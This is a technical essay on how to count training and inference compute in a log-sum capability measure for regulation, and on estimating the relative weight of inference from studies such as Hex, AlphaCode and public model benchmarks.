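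Measured curves have the shape we would expect if problem difficulty spans a wide but limited range. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* reports that accuracy commonly climbs from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute grows a hundredfold, or about 30 percentage points per OOM. Examples include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on versions of AIME, and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. Some combinations of model, method and benchmark have a shallower slope or stop below 80%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes nearly straight lines over the same middle range when a model attempts each problem many times and only the best answer counts. Over a wider range, the full curves are S-shaped.

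A straight line on a logarithmic axis means that each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before, which is why Ord calls logarithmic returns disappointing. Brute-force repetition produces the same shape, so a straight line is not evidence of an efficient method.

The logarithm of training compute follows from the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. If each extra OOM of training compute multiplies loss by 0.89, a loss of 1 falls by 0.11 with the first OOM and by 0.10 with the second, so over a few OOMs loss falls almost linearly with log(C_tr). Researchers commonly forecast accuracy by converting loss into a benchmark score with an S-shaped function, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe, and the middle of that curve is also nearly straight.

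The slope depends on the kind of training, however. On the o1 charts, Ord found that reinforcement learning compute had to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute to produce the same gain.

### Why two logarithmic trends do not guarantee a simple sum

Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line with log(C_tr) when inference is fixed, and in a straight line with log(C_inf) when training is fixed. The log-sum measure fits this pattern, but so does a formula with an extra term:

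a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf) + c log(C_tr) log(C_inf)

If c is above zero, models with more training gain more from each OOM of inference, though the line for any one model is still straight. OpenAI's two o1 charts each vary only one kind of compute, so they can't show whether c is zero. Testing that requires several models with different amounts of training, each run at several inference budgets.

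The simple sum is right only if more training reduces the inference compute needed for every task by the same factor. On a chart of performance against log inference compute, the whole curve then shifts left without changing shape. With a relative weight of 0.7, each OOM of training would have to reduce the inference compute needed for every task by a factor of about 27.

Forethought distinguishes this kind of shift from a steeper slope and a higher plateau, two improvements it considers more impressive. The log-sum measure can't represent either of them. In the ARC-AGI results, the change from the preview of o1 to the full release looks mostly like a shift, because the same performance cost about a third as much. The slope may also have increased slightly, but the chart has too few points to tell.

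### The skill-search model

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce these patterns. In their model of inference, which they call directed stochastic skill search, a task consists of m skills that the AI system must apply in the right order. At each step, the system has a probability r of choosing the next required skill and applying it successfully. If it fails, it keeps its progress and tries again, so it needs m/r steps on average. In their examples, each step takes 25 tokens, so a task takes 25m/r tokens on average.

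Ordinary differences between tasks then produce large differences in the number of tokens needed. A task with five skills and a success probability of 0.2 per step takes 625 tokens on average. One with 100 skills and a probability of 0.05 takes 50,000 tokens, or 1.9 OOMs more. The second task has more steps and each is harder, and the two effects multiply. This helps explain why the inference compute needed for different tasks might vary by several OOMs.

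The chance of success on any single task rises fairly suddenly on a logarithmic scale. If r is small, a task with 15 skills goes from a 10% to a 90% chance of success when the token budget roughly doubles. Benchmark scores rise smoothly mainly because they average over many tasks that become solvable at different budgets. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues therefore predict smooth gains when difficulty varies broadly and continuously, and sudden steps when tasks cluster at a few levels of difficulty.

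They compared simulated results with published AIME scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. For Claude, they assumed about 3.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training and tasks that need 2 to 15 skills. Simulated accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithms of training compute, inference compute and tokens. This is modest evidence, because they chose rounded parameter values to make the results resemble the published trends, including the range of task difficulty, which affects the slope. The simulation shows that the mechanism can produce logarithmic returns, but not that real models work this way.

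The same model also suggests why training and inference might combine as a product. The chance of completing one skill within t steps is

1 − (1 − r)^t ≈ 1 − e^(−rt)

The approximation holds when r is small, and its right-hand side depends only on the product rt, so a model with half the success probability per step does as well with twice as many steps. If r also grows as a power of training compute, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues don't assume, the result is a Cobb-Douglas function of training and inference compute. But if training never gave the model the skill, r is zero, and no number of steps will help.

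## What to count as training compute and as inference compute

Using the formula requires a value for C_inf, but Ellis-Mohr and colleagues do not define it where they propose the measure. Earlier in their paper, the same symbol stands for the total compute of all the tasks a model handles. But their argument for the measure is based on how training and inference trade off in performance, which depends on compute per task. There are at least four ways to read C_inf, and the resulting values differ by many orders of magnitude.

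### Four readings of C_inf

The table uses a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The model uses 5,000 tokens on a task by default, and its performance stops improving at 5 million tokens. It handles ten billion tasks at the default setting before its developer withdraws it. The last column gives C_OOM / a at a relative weight of 0.7.

| Reading of C_inf | FLOP | Score |
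|---|---|---|
| Per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 32.9 |
| Per task, default setting | 10¹⁵ | 35.5 |
| Per task, largest useful budget | 10¹⁸ | 37.6 |
| Total over the deployment | 10²⁵ | 42.5 |

A suitable reference budget for each reading would bring the four scores together, but the readings would still rank systems differently.

FLOP per token depends mostly on the model's size and hardly at all on how long it runs. OpenAI's o1 uses about the same FLOP per token whether it generates one sample or 1,000, so measuring inference compute as FLOP per token misses inference scaling.

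FLOP per task at the default setting describes what most users get, but a developer can change the default quickly, and a single figure doesn't show the large differences between tasks. Ord points out that a user might use 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on a deep mathematics problem and only the normal amount on an intuitive one.

FLOP per task at the largest useful budget comes closest to what a safety regulator wants to know, which is what the system can do when somebody tries hard. The budget is limited to useful compute because otherwise generating tokens that don't help would raise a system's score. But finding where performance stops improving requires running the model on real tasks at many budgets, and compute was appealing as a measure partly because it needs no such tests. Some of the models in the agent studies were still improving when they reached the token limit, so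 even careful testing may only give a lower bound. The largest useful budget also grows as developers find better ways to use long runs. In practice, a tester would have to fix the tasks and the budget in advance and report the score for that budget.

### Capability per task and scale of use

Total inference compute over a deployment measures how much people use a model, not how well it does one task. In the Epoch AI report *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imagine 300 million people who each send a model one query a day, at 1,000 tokens per query. The model would process about 110 trillion tokens a year. For a model the size of GPT-3, that would take about ten times as much compute as training it on the ideal amount of data.

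By the end of that year, total inference is 365 times what it was after the first day. This adds 2.6 OOMs to C_inf and, at a relative weight of 0.7, 1.8 to the score, although the model answers the last query no better than the first. Total inference would also be misleadingly low for a very capable model that a developer kept in-house for a few hard problems.

Ord shows that capability per task and scale of use can move in opposite directions. When training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of the model at once. Ord cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at a time, so a million copies become 10,000. With C_inf counted per task, the score rises by 1.4 while the number of simultaneous tasks falls by two OOMs. Under the fourth reading,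 the score doesn't change, because the chips are equally busy in both cases and total inference stays the same.

Whether compute per task or the number of tasks matters more depends on the harm. A single sophisticated cyberattack requires high capability on one task, whereas mass-produced fraud requires many copies of a merely adequate model. A regulator concerned with both harms needs both numbers, because their product, the total inference compute, doesn't distinguish between these cases. For the log-sum measure, C_inf should therefore be the inference compute per task.

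### The square-root rule

Even inference compute measured per task can add little information beyond C_tr. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that a single inference uses about the square root of the training compute, though this varies a lot between models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, the square root of which is 5.5 × 10¹¹, and it uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per inference. A single inference here is one forward pass, which produces one token, so a whole answer uses far more compute.

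The rule follows from the two approximations for training and inference. Suppose developers use k training tokens for every parameter, so that D = kN. Then C_tr ≈ 6kN², and the compute per token is

2N ≈ √(2C_tr / 3k)

If k is the same for all models, compute per token is proportional to the square root of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual estimate of the best ratio when only training compute is considered, it is about a fifth of that square root.

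Now suppose that all models also use the same number of tokens per task by default. Then log(C_inf) is half of log(C_tr) plus a constant, and the measure becomes

C_OOM = (a + b/2) log(C_tr) + constant

Including default inference compute makes the score rise faster with training compute, but the score still ranks models in the same order as training compute alone.

Real models depart from the rule, sometimes by a lot. One example in the European Commission's guidelines is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. Its training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the rule predicts 3.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The actual figure is 1.2 × 10⁹, 300 times lower. Developers train small models on this much data partly because small models are cheap to run. In such cases the inference term does add information about the size of the model.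 Only the number of tokens per task adds information about how much work a system does on a problem. That number varied little among ordinary chatbots but varies much more among reasoning models and agents.

### From tokens to FLOP

Testers usually report tokens, which the 2N rule converts into FLOP. The conversion matters when comparing models with different N, but it hardly matters for a single model, because ten times the tokens is about one OOM more inference compute whatever the value of N.

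OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are mixture-of-experts models with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters. They use about 7.2 × 10⁹ and 1.02 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, a difference of only 0.15 OOMs. Using the parameter counts in their names instead would give a sixfold difference, or almost 0.8 OOMs. Meta's Llama 3 405B is not a mixture of experts and uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, so each token takes about 112 times as much compute as one from gpt-oss-20b, a difference of about two OOMs. For closed models, companies seldom publish the number of active parameters, so outsiders can only guess how to convert tokens to FLOP.

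Long contexts add the compute for attention. In the formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, attention compute grows with the square of the output length, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. For a standard transformer with a short prompt, it adds a fraction of roughly

output tokens / (24 × network width)

to the 2N figure. The 3.8-billion-parameter model from the first section can serve as an example if its network is about 3,000 units wide. One chain of 100,000 tokens then takes 2.4 times the 2N figure, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A hundred separate answers of 1,000 tokens exceed the figure by only 1.4%. The two budgets looked equal under the 2N rule, but they differ by almost 0.4 OOMs. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that a mixture-of-experts design leaves attention compute largely unchanged, so in such models attention overtakes the rest at shorter lengths. Some newer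 designs reduce it by letting many layers look back only a short distance.

The formula of Ellis-Mohr and colleagues omits the forward passes needed for input tokens. This matters for agents, which process far more tokens than they generate. If an agent takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its context at each one, the model processes 100,000 tokens in total when the software caches earlier calculations, but 2.55 million when it feeds in the whole history again at every step. Reprocessing the history raises C_inf by 1.4 OOMs, although the agent does the same work. A reported token count may include the repeated tokens even when a cache avoids most of the compute.

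### Samples, verifiers, tools and teams

When a system draws many samples and returns one, C_inf has to include the compute for all of them and for the verifier, the part of the system that chooses which sample to return. If a second model of the same size reads every sample to score it, the verifier uses about as much compute as the generator, which doubles the total and adds 0.3 OOMs. A program that runs a few tests on each sample adds almost nothing, and a human judge adds no FLOP, although either may be the reason the method works. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues assume a perfect verifier that uses no compute, so their curves show less compute than a real system would need.

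Tools are harder to count. When an agent calls a search engine or runs a program, the text that comes back counts as input tokens, but the tool's own computation is left out. A language model that consults a chess engine could play at world-class level using a few hundred tokens per move, with the engine doing nearly all the analysis. Adding the engine's operations to C_inf would not help much, because there is no reason to expect an operation in a chess engine to contribute the same amount to capability as one in a language model. It is cleaner to restrict C_inf to the FLOP of AI models, list the tools separately, and compare only systems with similar tools. If a tool is itself a language model, its FLOP belong in C_inf.

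For a team of agents, C_inf is the sum over all of them, including the compute they use to read one another's messages. Copies of a single model share one C_tr, but a mixed team has several values, and the formula takes only one. Erben and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and then joins them into one. Adding the amounts would give 10²⁶, an OOM more, but capability might not rise to match. They recommend counting only the largest amount, though they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide FLOP. The same rule would suit a team whose strongest member handles most of the task. It would overstate the capability of a team in which a strong model writes a short plan and much weaker models carry it out.

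### Rollouts: inference spent on training

The boundary between the two terms is also unclear, because developers run models to train them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. This takes forward passes, just as answering a user does.

Rollouts can use more compute than the updates that follow them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning run on a 32-billion-parameter model in which inference took about four times as much compute as the updates. The gap was far larger for AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go entirely through games against itself. Erben and colleagues put the search behind each move at 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move at 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

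How much this changes the score depends on where the rollouts are counted. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 10²⁴ for reinforcement-learning updates and 4 × 10²⁴ for rollouts. The released model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per task, equal to the reference budget, and the relative weight is 0.7.

| Treatment of the rollouts | C_tr | C_inf per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as training | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 25.00 |
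| Leave out | 6 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 24.78 |
| Count as inference, spread over ten billion tasks | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 24.88 |
| Count as inference, spread over 100 million tasks | 6 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ | 25.91 |

The last two rows describe the same model with different numbers of users, and the version with fewer users scores one point higher. That is a good reason to count rollouts in C_tr rather than C_inf. Rollouts improve the weights and so help with every later task, whereas inference after release helps only with the task at hand.

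Smaller accounting choices matter less because the measure is logarithmic. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. Leaving those operations out entirely would lower the score by at most 0.1. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute within 30%, an error of less than 0.2 OOMs in either direction.

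### Synthetic data and distillation

Erben and colleagues count an operation as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because the current model generates them.

Synthetic data, training material written by an AI model, usually fails both tests. Another developer could train on the same text, so Erben and colleagues treat it like any other dataset and leave out the compute used to generate it. They acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The European Commission's guidelines include the forward passes used to generate synthetic data unless the data is public. They also include rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count.

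The size of the disagreement varies. *RODS* (2026), a system that writes new practice tasks for an agent during its training, used eight chips for training and eight more for data generation over the same 56 hours. Including the second group doubles the chip-hours but less than doubles the FLOP, because generation needs no backward passes. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generation took about 3,500 chip-hours, compared with 61,000 for the experiments, so including it adds only 0.02 OOMs. Generation also cost about $2,800 in fees for closed models, which nobody outside the companies that run those models can convert into FLOP with any confidence.

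Data can also move between the categories. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes training student models on attempts that a teacher model had written during its own reinforcement learning. One teacher model for mathematics had produced about 240,000 attempts, and reusing them saved the researchers from generating 96,000 new ones. Under the two questions, the compute used to generate these attempts counts towards the teacher's total, because the attempts depended on the teacher's state, but not towards the student's, because the student uses them as a dataset. Under the Commission's rule, the student's total would also include this compute if the data was private.

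*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) separates the compute used to discover better outputs from the compute used to learn from them. Training a student on saved rollouts takes only the second kind, so the student's C_tr can be small compared with the compute that made its abilities possible.

Distillation in general, training a student to imitate a teacher, has the same effect. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's inference when it produces signals specifically for the student, but neither they nor the Commission counts the teacher's own training. Distillation can also lower C_inf. According to *MENTOR* (2025), its practical purpose is to replace repeated inference by a large model with one-time training of a small one. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the student also learned its teacher's more concise reasoning and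 gave shorter answers.

Both changes lower the score even if performance stays the same. Suppose a student matches its teacher on a task with a tenth of the training compute and a tenth of the inference compute per answer. At a relative weight of 0.7, the student scores 1.7 lower than the teacher. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would slightly more than close the gap in the training term, but it would also credit every student of that teacher with the same large amount, however little it had learned. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out what share of an auxiliary model's training compute is reflected in a student's abilities.

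## Estimating the relative weight of inference

Experiments can estimate the relative weight, b/a, for which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give no value. The idea is to find two systems that perform equally well, one of which uses less training compute and more inference compute than the other. Their scores must be equal, so what the system loses on training it regains on inference:

a × (OOMs of training saved) = b × (OOMs of inference added)

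If reaching the same capability with one OOM less training compute takes x OOMs more inference compute, then the relative weight of inference, b/a, is 1/x. For example, if x is 2, each OOM of inference is worth half an OOM of training, so b/a is 0.5. On a chart with logarithmic axes and inference on the vertical axis, x is the steepness of the equal-capability curve.

### Hex, where an experimenter can vary both inputs

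The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 Hex agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the agent explores a tree of possible continuations, and a larger tree takes more inference compute.

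The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each pair play 1,024 games. Jones then used the results to give each snapshot an Elo rating. In this system, which is also used in chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

All the agents trained with trees of 64 positions. Jones then let agents for the 9×9 board play with trees of 1 to 512 positions and looked for the combinations of training and inference compute that reached the same rating. On logarithmic axes, these combinations lay close to straight lines. Ten times as much training compute allowed agents to reach the same rating with about 15 times less inference compute, until the tree had shrunk to a single position. Since log₁₀(15) is 1.18, the relative weight of inference is 1/1.18, or about 0.85.

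Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position the agent might meet.

Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI repeated the analysis with agents that all followed the same rule for increasing network size, and found that the trade-off between training and inference was less constant. Among weak players, one OOM of training replaced about 1.6 OOMs of inference, a relative weight of 0.6. Among players close to perfect, 1.6 OOMs of training replaced only 1.1 OOMs of inference, a relative weight of 1.5. Search was harder to replace at this level because a larger network was not enough to play perfectly. Jones's 0.85 lies between these two weights.

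Hex is well suited to this estimate because the experimenter controls both training and inference compute, and every agent learns by the same method. But it is a small game, and no agent used more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP in training, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold.

### Sampling, search and smaller models

Villalobos and Atkinson looked at four techniques besides tree search, mostly by fitting curves to other researchers' data. They summarized the results as rough exchange rates for different kinds of task. The last column converts these into relative weights.

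| Kind of task | Training saved (OOMs) | Inference added (OOMs) | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | about 2 | 2 to 3 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The best evidence on sampling came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its many attempts at a problem, one OOM of training was worth about 1.45 OOMs of inference, which gives a relative weight of 0.69. When every attempt counted, extra samples kept helping for much longer. The last row of the table is based on that result, but Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in it because they extended their fitted curve over about twice the range of the data.

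The other techniques change how much compute a model uses per token. One is to train a smaller model on more data. Written in terms of training and inference compute using the 6ND and 2N rules, the Chinchilla scaling law implies that a developer can cut inference by 0.7 OOMs in exchange for 1.2 OOMs more training, a relative weight of 1.7. Another technique is pruning, which removes the least important parameters and retrains the model after each round. In the largest image models that Villalobos and Atkinson examined, pruning cut inference by about one OOM in exchange for 0.7 OOMs more training, a relative weight of 0.7. They did not quantify the tradeoff for chain of thought because in 2023 there was little data on how its benefits grew with length.

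The weight also depends on the direction of the exchange. In the table, adding inference to save training gives weights of 1 or less. For the opposite exchange, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that saving one OOM of inference usually requires one to two more OOMs of training, which gives weights of 1 to 2. This difference is expected if equal-capability curves bend. The lower weights are the relevant ones for judging a released model that somebody runs with more inference compute.

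Ord's weight of 0.7 corresponds to 1.43 OOMs of inference for each OOM of training. It lies inside all three ranges in the table, almost exactly matches the AlphaCode result, and is somewhat below Jones's figure. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson for the range of 0.5 to 1 that contains his weight. Ord has also written that, according to both Jones and Epoch AI, 100 times more training is equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more inference, which implies a weight of 0.67. But Jones's own rate, 15 times more inference for each 10 times more training, gives 225 times.

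### Public language models

These studies predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla made a more recent estimate by combining test results from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's training compute figures. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into half-OOM bands of training compute and eight bands of token use, averaged the ten best scores in each combination, and then found how many tokens models in each training compute band needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond.

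Models with about 10²⁴ FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and models with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 OOMs, which would make the relative weight 0.71, almost the same as Ord's. But the token counts give a smaller difference:

log(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log(14.4) = 1.16

The relative weight is then 0.86. The appendix names these token counts as the source of the 1.4 figure, so the two should agree.

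Token counts also don't directly measure FLOP, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Models with more training compute usually have more active parameters and so use more FLOP per token, which makes the true gap in inference compute smaller than 1.16 OOMs. The table shows how the weight changes with the number of active parameters.

| Active parameters of the more heavily trained model | Gap in inference compute (OOMs) | b/a |
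|---|---|---|
| Same as the other model | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| 1.4 times as many | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 times as many | 0.68 | 1.47 |

The standard recipe divides a tenfold increase in training compute equally between parameters and data, so parameters grow by a factor of about 3. The factor can be smaller, as with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, where the larger one used nine times as much training compute but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. Without parameter counts for the models in the comparison, the GPQA result is compatible with any weight from about 0.9 to 1.5.

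The bands add further uncertainty, because models in two bands nominally one OOM apart can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs of training compute. With equal active parameters, that alone would allow weights from 0.43 to 1.3. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about one OOM more tokens than those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. That gives a weight of about 1 before any correction for model size.

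Epoch AI's comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests a lower weight. Longer thinking improved performance about as much as a threefold increase in training compute (0.5 OOMs) and made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer (1 to 1.3 OOMs), so the relative weight is about 0.4 to 0.5. Model size doesn't affect this estimate because it compares one model with itself. If we also credit inference with the gain from the reasoning training that made long thinking possible, the total gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, and the weight rises to between 0.8 and 1.

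### Fitting a and b by regression

With enough data, there is no need to look for pairs of equally capable systems. A researcher could collect results for many models, run each at several inference budgets, and fit the equation

performance = constant + a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf) + error

Linear regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors. The relative weight is b divided by a.

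The smallest useful dataset has four scores, from two models at two budgets each. Ruiloba Portilla used this design for the two gpt-oss models at low and high reasoning effort. As a made-up example, suppose high effort uses ten times as many tokens and adds 10 percentage points to each model's score, while the larger model leads by 12 points at either setting. The larger model used nine times as much training compute, a difference of 0.95 OOMs, so a is 12/0.95 = 12.6 points per OOM. If we ignore the small difference in active parameters, b is 10 points per OOM and the relative weight b/a is 0.8.

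This design has the advantage that both models come from the same developer and date. But two models at the same effort setting may use different numbers of tokens, in which case part of the 12-point lead comes from inference. And with so few scores, one unlucky test run can change the estimate a lot.

#### Measuring performance

Percentage scores are awkward to use in a regression because they flatten near 0 and 100. One alternative comes from the statistics of school exams. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

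p = σ(d(θ − z))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ability has no ceiling, so it suits a straight-line fit better than a percentage does. In this model, though, extra attempts change k and leave θ alone. To estimate b, a researcher would have to estimate a separate ability for each model at each inference budget.

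#### Release date and better algorithms

The most serious bias comes from algorithmic progress over time. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more training compute and longer reasoning, so a regression that omits algorithms attributes their effect to compute.

The error can be large. Suppose inference budgets stay the same while raw training compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and effective compute, which includes better algorithms, grows by 1.1. The regression then overstates a by a factor of 1.8, and a true relative weight of 0.7 comes out as 0.38. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5x to 10x a year. The same true weight would come out as 0.54 at the low end and 0.26 at the high end. If inference budgets grew over the same period, the regression would attribute some of the gains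 from better algorithms to b instead, and it could overstate the relative weight.

Adding the release date to the regression helps only if the inputs do not all rise together. It is safer to estimate the two weights from separate comparisons. Running one model at several inference budgets gives b, the weight on inference, because the model's algorithms and training stay the same. To get a, the weight on training, we can compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods.

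#### Selection and measurement error

Averaging only the top scorers, as Ruiloba Portilla did, creates another bias. The ten best results are the top fifth of a band with 50 results, but they are the whole of a band with ten. Crowded bands therefore look better than sparse ones even when the models are equally good. The best small models with long reasoning are also likely to be recent ones with better algorithms. Their high scores then look like an effect of inference, which makes the estimate of b/a too high.

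Errors in training compute have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and random errors in an input shrink its estimated effect. If true training compute has a standard deviation of 1 OOM across models and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the estimate of a is a fifth too low and the estimate of b/a is a quarter too high, provided that training and inference compute are unrelated.

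A model that chooses how long to think will often write more on questions that are hard for it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that correct reasoning may tend to finish earlier than mistaken reasoning. A regression on the number of tokens the model chose to use could therefore make long answers appear to cause failure. Setting token budgets in advance avoids this.

### Experiments that vary training and inference together

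Researchers can avoid most of these biases by training the models themselves or using a family with well-documented training. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used the Pythia models, which the researchers describe as the only public family they knew of that varies parameter count and training data in small steps, covers many OOMs of compute, and has known token counts throughout. Each model made many attempts at 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests. The fitted effect of training compute changed with the number of attempts allowed per problem, so even *a* can depend on the inference budget at which it is measured.

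Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted one equation to training and inference together. They used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and eight simple language tasks. Inference scaling meant drawing k samples and counting a question as solved if any of them was correct. Their equation adds a term for k to the Chinchilla law:

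L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is a measure of error, N and D are parameters and training tokens as before, and the other letters are fitted constants. Inference uses 2Nk FLOP for each token the system delivers.

This equation also implies a relative weight. If N stays fixed, an OOM of training means ten times more data and an OOM of inference means ten times more samples. Comparing how much a small proportional increase in each reduces the error gives

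b/a = (γG/k^γ) / (βB/D^β)

The weight falls by a factor of 10^γ with each tenfold increase in samples and rises with more training data, so a single value of b/a can only describe a limited range of budgets. *Parcae* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that improve an answer by passing it through the same layers repeatedly, since each extra pass helps less than the one before.

Roberts and colleagues also found that two systems with the same training and inference compute can perform very differently. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they gave every model 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP of inference per delivered token. The best model trained with the standard recipe had 455 million parameters, could generate about two samples within the inference limit, and solved 27.3% of the questions. A model with 37 million parameters, trained on about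 twelve times as much text, could generate 27 samples and solved 49.9%.

The log-sum measure gives these two systems the same score, but the smaller model does better because its developers planned for repeated sampling. A regression that mixes such models with models designed for single answers could attribute the difference to either inference compute or training compute, depending on which models are in the data. Recording parameters and training tokens separately, or comparing only models that suit their inference budgets, would avoid this problem. The experiment is a limited guide to large systems because all the models were tiny by current standards and a perfect judge checked the samples.

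### Reinforcement learning has its own exchange rate

C_tr sums pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, but a FLOP of each may not be equally useful. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found that reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain, which gives inference a weight of 2 relative to reinforcement learning. Relative to pre-training, Ord gives inference a weight of about 0.67. Together, these weights imply that a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would match a 1,000-fold increase in inference or a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

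The relative weight of inference, when measured against total training compute, therefore depends on which part of training is growing. In one of Ord's examples, a developer increases reinforcement learning tenfold, which raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. This improves the model as much as about half an OOM of inference would, but log(C_tr) rises by only 0.037. Comparing the two models by total training compute would give a relative weight of 0.037/0.5, or about 0.07. Once reinforcement learning makes up nearly all of the training compute, the same method would give a weight close to 2.

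Ord's rate rests largely on two charts for o1, with some support from later OpenAI models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the returns to reinforcement learning might be higher than Ord's reading suggests, in which case the weight of inference relative to reinforcement learning would be below 2.

### What developers' spending implies

How developers divide their compute offers an indirect estimate. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, B, expects to handle n tasks, and wants the highest log-sum score on each. The developer pays for training once and for inference n times:

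C_tr + n C_inf = B

At the best split, an extra FLOP is equally valuable in either use. In training, it raises the score in proportion to a/C_tr. In inference, it is shared among n tasks and raises the score on each in proportion to b/(n C_inf). Setting the two equal gives

C_tr / (n C_inf) = a/b

Total training compute and total inference compute should therefore be in the ratio a to b. At a relative weight of 0.7, training gets 59% of the compute and inference 41%. The number of tasks doesn't affect this split, only how much inference each task gets. With a weight of 1 and a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the developer would use 10²⁵ FLOP for training and could use 10¹⁵ on each of ten billion tasks, or 10¹⁷ on each of 100 million. If a FLOP costs more for one use than the other, the same ratio applies to spending instead.

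Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives the same rule from exchange rates. It uses Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that roughly one OOM of training compute can be traded for one OOM of inference compute, and concludes that developers should allocate similar amounts of compute to each. For example, a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could increase training tenfold and cut inference tenfold. Performance would stay the same, while total compute would fall from 101 units to 20.

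We can also reverse this argument and infer the weight from how much compute is actually used for training and inference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI compared this with a typical training run of about 10 trillion tokens. Each training token takes three times as much compute as an inference token, so the run uses as much compute as 30 trillion tokens of inference, and the implied relative weight is 36/30, or 1.2. Epoch AI calls the comparison naive because it ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

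Even exact spending figures would be weak evidence about the weight, because a developer loses little by choosing a somewhat wrong split. An equal split wastes less than 2% of the compute if the true weight is 0.7, and less than 6% if it is 0.5 or 2. Equal spending is therefore weak evidence for a weight of exactly 1. Epoch AI makes the related point that the best amounts of training and inference compute would differ by a factor of 10 or more only if the exchange rate were below 0.1 or above 10.

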